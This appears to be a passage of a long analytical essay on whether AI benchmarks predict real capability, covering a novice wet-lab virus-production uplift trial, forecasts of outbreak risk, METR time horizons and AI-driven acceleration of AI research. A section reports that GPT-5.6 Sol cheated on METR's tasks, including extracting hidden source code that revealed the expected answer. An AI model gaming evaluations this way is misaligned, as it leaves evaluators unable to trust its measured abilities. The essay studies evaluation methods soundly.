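| Virus production (core) | 14 of 77 (18%) | 9 of 76 (12%) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 of 77 (10%) | 5 of 76 (7%) | 0.290 |
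| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |

The models seem to have helped most with cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. With five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one P value that low about 12% of the time.

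Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, or 16 of 17 according to Active Site's summary. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones. A few people who do well can therefore put their group ahead at every step of a task. A statistical analysis of how far people got estimated the probability that the models helped them progress at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

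### What nine completions can rule out

The group with models would have been ahead with two more completions. Its completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them, a gain of almost 22 percentage points. The trial rules out a gain that large, since the 95% interval for the difference extends only to a gain of 7 points. But completion was much lower than they had assumed, and at the observed rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

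A likelihood ratio shows how much the result should change the estimate of someone who expected a large effect. With the underlying completion rate set to its best-fitting value under each hypothesis, four and five completions are about 2.6 times as probable if the models make no difference as they are if the models double the rate. They are about seven times as probable under "no difference" as under a tripling. Someone who considered only "no difference" and "double", and thought them equally likely, should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 28%.

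The headline result also depends on which people succeeded at which tasks. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine people without them, but only four of those fourteen completed the whole core sequence, while five of the nine did.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. It accounts for differences in skill between people and moves the estimated effect on each task towards the average effect. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper limit is the same as in the simpler comparison by coincidence. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

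The same trial therefore gives a ratio of either 0.79 or 1.32 for completing the core sequence. The higher figure relies partly on the assumption that the models' effects on different tasks are related. That is reasonable if models help in a general way, such as by suggesting what to do next, but less so if they give good instructions for growing cells and wrong DNA sequences for cloning. The participants' conversations with the models suggest that this second pattern was common. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

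### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Median prediction for the core sequence | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
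|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The ratios in the table compare group medians, so they may differ from what a typical member of each group expected.

The virologists made the least accurate predictions of both completion rates, but they expected the smallest proportional benefit from models. Their ratio of 1.3 is close to the later estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. They were most wrong about how many beginners would succeed without AI. The groups were small, though, and a different sample of virologists might have done better.

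Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. Their median probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues define such an outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, whether it starts deliberately or by accident. By their count, 26 forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most lowered them slightly. The forecasters had also seen each other's predictions by then, which may account for some of the change.

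If a single forecaster moved from 0.3% to 0.2%, the implied likelihood ratio would be about two thirds. A small change makes sense, because a novice's success in the laboratory is only one of many things that affect the risk of an outbreak. An accident at a professional laboratory or people who already have the necessary training could also cause one.

The forecasters also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial. If the success rate were five times as high with models as without them (25% versus 5%), their median estimate of the outbreak risk would only about double, to 0.7%.

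Their median prediction was that 7% of the people with models would complete the core sequence in a real repeat of the trial in 2026. A trial of the same size would be a poor test of that prediction, because even if the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 would have between two and ten completions about 95% of the time.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site says it plans to repeat its study as models improve.

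### Other studies of uplift

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how much models help novices with computer-based biology problems. They recruited 57 people and used eight sets of problems, including the VCT and LAB-Bench. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems.

Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but they also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

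By the same measure, access to models in the laboratory trial multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 for cell culture and 0.8 for the core sequence. Both studies used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results is not simply due to better models in one of them. Someone growing cells still has to do the work, and can't just copy the model's answer as they could on a written test.

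Even on written questions, novices often failed to get the full benefit of the models. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. Novices with models beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but a few participants had found some of its questions online. Only ten people without a scientific background took most of the written tests, so the results may also depend heavily on who they were.

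*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

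After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The figure for the other group is unclear, because Romero-Severson and colleagues report one success on each attempt but a total of three. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the study provides little evidence about how a novice would do alone.

The study's observations of how people used the models are more useful. In an early version of it, a model that could handle video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to disappear with o1, but people complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

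A robot can do some of the work that requires a steady hand. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for a laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The nine experts who tried the task scored 20% on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded in all ten of their runs.

Liu and colleagues then used an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, to run a real robot. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, loaded its code and sent back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. This is fairly weak evidence of reliability, since a system with only a 37% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding all three times.

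The model did better with the real robot than in the simulation. Liu and colleagues suggest that it didn't always check its work in the simulation, while with the real robot the assistant kept returning the code to it until the code ran without errors. A benchmark can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate what a model achieves in practice.

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial also had access to o4-mini, yet few assembled their DNA correctly. They had to work out which materials they needed, while the assistant started with a commercial kit and gave the model the kit's instructions, so the novices' low success rate can't be attributed entirely to poor manual skill.

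### Explanations for the gap

The trial included o3, the model that had outscored 94% of the virologists, so the age of the models doesn't explain why models with high benchmark scores gave no clear benefit in the laboratory. The trial's result may not apply to newer models, which may give better advice or be easier for a beginner to use.

Some of the gap between "beats the experts" and "no significant effect" may not be real, because the trial could easily have missed a benefit that doubled the completion rate.

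The two kinds of study also make different comparisons. The VCT compared a model with experts, while the trial compared novices who had models with novices who had the internet. A model can know more virology than an expert and still add little to what a beginner can learn from videos. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

The popularity of videos suggests that manual skill matters, because many techniques are easier to copy than to describe, but manual skill alone doesn't explain the results for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of each group succeeded, and the models seemed to help. The models gave no visible benefit in molecular cloning, where participants first had to choose the right DNA fragments and other materials.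 Participants with models requested materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the right ones.

This suggests that wrong advice hindered cloning more than poor manual skill did. An expert might have noticed the errors and asked again, but a beginner often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Benchmark questions usually avoid this difficulty because experts write them in precise technical language and include all the relevant details.

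Participants may also have used the models poorly. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although a picture of an experiment could help a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. That comparison is inconclusive because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much anyone used the models, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

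Of these explanations, low statistical power and the difficulty of getting accurate answers have the most direct support. A trial that gave some novices much more training with the models would help show whether poor questions or poor advice limited the novices' success. If the extra training raised their success rate, the original trial probably underestimated what a determined user could achieve.

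### Correlates of uplift

METR reports that four leading models came out during the trial. It puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. However, evaluators can reuse a benchmark on each new model.

SecureBio, which developed the VCT, proposes using occasional trials to find out which benchmark results predict real benefits. It calls such results "correlates of uplift", by analogy with vaccine research, in which scientists use easily measured signs of immunity to estimate how well a vaccine protects people. The method would work roughly as follows:

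1. Researchers run a trial and keep a detailed record of what participants ask, what the models answer and what happens in the laboratory.
2. They identify the points where a model helped someone past a problem or led them into one.
3. They find or write benchmark questions that test the same points.
4. They check whether models that do better on those questions also help people more in the laboratory.
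5. Evaluators use the questions to estimate the effect of each new model until the next trial.

Suppose that 60 people fail at cloning, 24 of them after bad advice from a model. Researchers put the same questions to a newer model, which gives good advice in 18 of the 24 cases. With the newer model's advice on these points, at most 18 of the 60 people, or 30%, would have succeeded. The real number would probably be lower, because some would have ignored the advice or failed at a later step. They might also have asked different questions after a better answer, so replaying old conversations can give only a rough estimate.

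The existing trial can provide some of the records but not the comparison between models in step 4. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so their results don't show how much each model helped. For that comparison, researchers would need to give different models to different groups, or repeat the trial with later models.

A trial would also need about 350 people in each group, compared with the 76 and 77 in this one, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Measuring progress through individual steps would require fewer people, but researchers would have to show that getting further through the steps predicts finishing the work.

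A benchmark is a good substitute for a trial only if, once we know a model's score, nothing else about the model would help us predict how much it helps novices. This condition would fail if two models scored equally well but one explained its answers more clearly to a beginner. It would also fail if a developer trained a model on similar questions, raising its score without improving its laboratory advice.

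In the METR post, one of the trial's co-authors suggests running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use between trials. On that schedule, developers would sometimes release a model before anyone knew how much it helped novices. If a trial later found a large effect, the developer could still strengthen the safeguards, unless it had published the model's weights.

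## Do benchmark scores show that a model can do long tasks and AI research?

Testing whether a model can do AI research is even harder than testing whether it can help a novice in the laboratory. A research project can take months, and experts may disagree about whether its result is any good. Evaluators care about this ability because a model that could do AI research could help build its own successors, which might then do the same work faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

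Many forecasts of when models might begin to do AI research rely on two inferences. They use a model's benchmark scores to predict its time horizon, then treat a long time horizon as evidence that the model can do research. Support can weaken at each step, so both need checking.

### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed describing a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. The 50% time horizon is the time that skilled people typically take over tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the organisation calculates it:

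1. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes a geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools.
3. Reviewers check for attempts in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

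The curve has this form:

chance of success = logistic(slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length))

In METR's original set of tasks, the slope averaged about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a time horizon of four hours would have a 65% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 35% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be about 48 minutes.

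A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one four-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

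The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with no background knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new hires, who take longer than someone who already knows the code.

### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. No task was longer than 30 hours.

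By then the best models were completing most of the tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model failed only a few of the longest tasks, METR couldn't tell whether the model's horizon was 20 hours or 200, because it had no tasks that were long enough.

The uncertainty is already large below that limit. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The curve METR uses is also very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

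A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
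| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It judged from this evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR thus used benchmark scores in place of the time horizon, which they would normally help to predict.

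### Predicting the horizon from an index

Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly doubled METR's time horizon. As a formula, this rule is:

predicted horizon = earlier model's horizon × 2^(gain in ECI ÷ 5)

GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0, and METR's January estimate of its horizon was 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155.6. At five points per doubling, the 5.6-point gain equals 1.12 doublings, so the rule predicts a horizon of about 465 minutes, or 7.8 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours, about one and a half times as long. The rule would have matched that estimate if the horizon doubled every 3.2 points.

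The two measurements aren't fully comparable, because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting between them, in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file later listed a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 8% below the 5.3 hours in the January results. Reducing GPT-5's horizon by the same 8% would lower the prediction for Opus 4.6 to 7.1 hours. The prediction would be only 5.0 hours if it used the 2.3 hours that METR had measured for GPT-5 on its older set of tasks.

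GPT-5's horizon is itself uncertain. Its 95% interval in January ran from 117 to 480 minutes, so the rule predicts anywhere from 4.2 to 17.4 hours. METR's 12 hours falls within that range, but this is weak support for the rule, because the measurement was compatible with anything from 5 to 66 hours and the test would have been difficult to fail.

In a more elaborate forecast from February 2026, adding one model reversed the order of two others. The forecaster added scores from four recent benchmarks to the ECI's data and fitted the index to the time horizons of eight models. The first version put Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly because of its high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of the same benchmarks. Adding those scores made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and a coding benchmark look harder,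 which put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus.

METR measured about 12 hours for Opus and 6.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which matched the original order. The forecaster had distrusted the gap because they suspected that developers had published their most flattering scores. Their own guesses were about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Forecasts from Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which uses the same method but adds its internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the values for Mythos Preview only as points on a chart. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the values off the chart and fitted a straight line between the AECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the 50% horizons.

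Anthropic published new index values when it released Claude Opus 4.8, and AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeated the calculation.

| Model | 50% horizon, first forecast | 50% horizon, revised | 80% horizon, first forecast | 80% horizon, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 hours | – | 2.8 hours |
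| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours |

The forecast for Mythos Preview fell by 16% although the model hadn't changed. Anthropic had based the new values on 11 evaluations instead of 25, which slightly changed every model's score. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in the index becomes a large change in hours.

METR published its result for Mythos Preview between the two forecasts. The 50% horizon was above 16 hours, which was too long to measure accurately, so that figure couldn't test the forecast. The 80% horizon was within METR's measurable range. It was 3 hours 6 minutes, a little over half of the 5.5 hours predicted.

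AB Statistical Consulting replied that METR had tested an early version of the model, while the AECI was for the version Anthropic launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some hacking tests, so a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. But this explanation came after the forecast had missed. Only a measurement of the launch version could show whether the relationship still held, and AB Statistical Consulting acknowledged that METR hadn't published one.

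The evidence for this first inference is therefore quite good for models with horizons of a few hours and very thin for longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a new METR assessment published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The human completion times for many of the new tasks are estimates.

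### Horizons in other kinds of work

Models' horizons differ between kinds of work, which weakens a long horizon in software as evidence about research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system, which METR assessed by a different method, doubled about every 20 months.

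METR ran almost none of these tests itself. For many benchmarks it had only each model's overall score, so it assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated which horizon would produce that score. The result can depend heavily on the slope. If a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks lasting 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, a model that scores 80% would have a horizon of 6.8 hours with a slope of 0.6, but 3.9 hours with a slope of 1.2. METR found that the true slope on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was much steeper than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

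A time horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work. Questions about long videos were hardly more difficult for models than questions about short ones, perhaps because answering takes about the same number of steps whatever the video's length. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR had expected a clear relationship because the jobs resemble the tasks in other software benchmarks.

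METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. For automated research, a model's weakest skill may matter more than its average skill. If a model could write code for days without help but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running, a researcher would still have to choose them.

METR also warned that benchmark tasks nearly always need few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR expected these tasks to be easier than real work in the same field but did not know by how much.

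### Tests of research itself

There is strong evidence that models have skills related to research. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the speed-up its models achieve on a piece of training code has risen from about 3 times to 52 times. The company reported this result itself, and models do best at tasks like this one, where there is a number to improve.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more demanding version of the task that METR set. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work and costs roughly $2,500.

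Six models started from a recent record and could each spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. METR summarised the results as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than the person only below that budget. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

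These results are compatible with a 52-fold speed-up, because a model can speed up code that much only if the code is inefficient enough to begin with. The volunteers had already made the speedrun 33 times faster, so the easy improvements were gone. Researchers at leading AI companies also usually start after the easy improvements have been made. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, but that many were not very original.

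METR's November assessment also tested abilities that the speedrun doesn't measure. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR included these tasks because research requires judgements that no computer can check automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards open-ended tasks but said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

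People grade such tests, so the results depend partly on the graders' standards. METR's staff may have set a high standard for evaluations in their own specialty, and most human proposals might fail it too. A success rate for people who had the same instructions would make the result much easier to interpret.

### Real tasks inside AI companies

AI companies can observe models doing actual research. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and both the success rates and the human times are estimates.

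Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single time horizon for research would hide most of this variation.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's data to challenge the forecasts. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents complete real tasks 80% of the time only if the tasks take a person about 16 minutes or less. He had already raised this figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. The corresponding figure for Google is about nine minutes. Horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

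Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's researchers already know their code. Naam mentions estimates that a person with the relevant expertise can be up to ten times as fast. If expertise accounted for a full factor of ten, a factor of about 3.3 would remain for OpenAI.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That conclusion depends on the choice of 80%. One can see why from a rough calculation that fits METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published success rates and places each group of tasks at the middle of its range.

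| OpenAI's research tasks | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either group. It agrees with Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he used more data and adjusted them.

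An evaluator who wants to know whether agents can work without supervision should give more weight to Naam's 80% figure. If researchers can check results with little effort and discard the failures, a 50% success rate may be enough to save them a lot of time, and progress looks much faster by that standard.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

A model might greatly speed up research without being able to do it alone. Anthropic has set itself a threshold based on speed, reached when AI helps it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. In September it again found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress due to AI.

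In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support the company's position on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its wording and small sample, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work.

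METR (2026) returned to the question in September, testing Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The five tasks included a cheaper version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments to judge. METR used them to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published its conclusions on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering other evidence too, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate,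 though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at that point.

This is much closer to direct evidence than a time horizon is, but readers can check very little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

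The main published figure also comes from benchmark scores. The AECI can show that models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers, but not at choosing research directions. The result also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says that the data from public models alone could also be explained by Mythos Preview being a one-off jump, with no change in the rate of progress.

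Other causes may account for some of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, and doubted that AI was the main cause in late 2025. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly documented progress came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

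Staff told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them rather than by doing research independently. Anthropic could therefore reach its threshold while its models still could not design a useful evaluation. People who argue over whether "AI can do AI research" should say whether they mean that AI can do the research alone or that it can help people do it faster.

### A short delay or a missing ability

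Supporters of short forecasts can accept that models do worse on real tasks than on benchmarks and still expect the gap to close soon. A horizon that is 33 times too short is about five doublings behind. If real-task horizons double every four months, as METR's original chart suggested for benchmarks, they will reach the predicted level in about 20 months. METR found similar growth in computer use, where horizons were far shorter, which suggests that short horizons can still grow quickly.

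In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expect an even shorter delay. After METR's report on Anthropic, they all concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, had previously put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

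They start from METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of that doubling on a multiplicative scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. With METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 for the acceleration, the same share would give factors of 1.2 and 2.4. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to AI's contribution reaching 1.7 by November.

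A surprise that large is a good reason to revise the model, but the revised forecasts depend heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Several of the group's methods also extrapolate a recent trend linearly or exponentially. One of them uses staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them, a kind of evidence that METR criticised in May.

The opposing argument is that research needs abilities the benchmarks don't test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR acknowledges in most of its tasks: a computer scores every solution, the model doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. A researcher who chooses the wrong question may waste months of computing time before anyone notices. We would learn little about whether a model can choose the right question by extending METR's trend to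 longer tasks of the same kind.

A missing ability could also limit how much the others help. In a discussion of Anthropic's rising code output, METR's Thomas Kwa and his readers considered the extreme case in which research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If AI makes coding instantaneous, a researcher who spent half her time on it can at most double her output, and one who spent 80% can increase it fivefold. Once the remaining work takes up all her time, higher coding benchmark scores no longer indicate faster research. METR did not find a significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

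There is fairly strong evidence that models speed up research when people choose the questions and check the results. The evidence that models can do those two jobs themselves is weak, and a longer time horizon on automatically scored tasks adds little to it. Developers use reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, so models' coding could keep improving while their judgement lags behind.

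Running later models on METR's November tasks would help tell the two explanations apart. If the gap is only a delay, those models should soon match people at judging arguments and design some evaluations that METR's researchers want to use. If several generations of models double their time horizons in software but still produce no useful evaluations, a missing ability will look much more likely.
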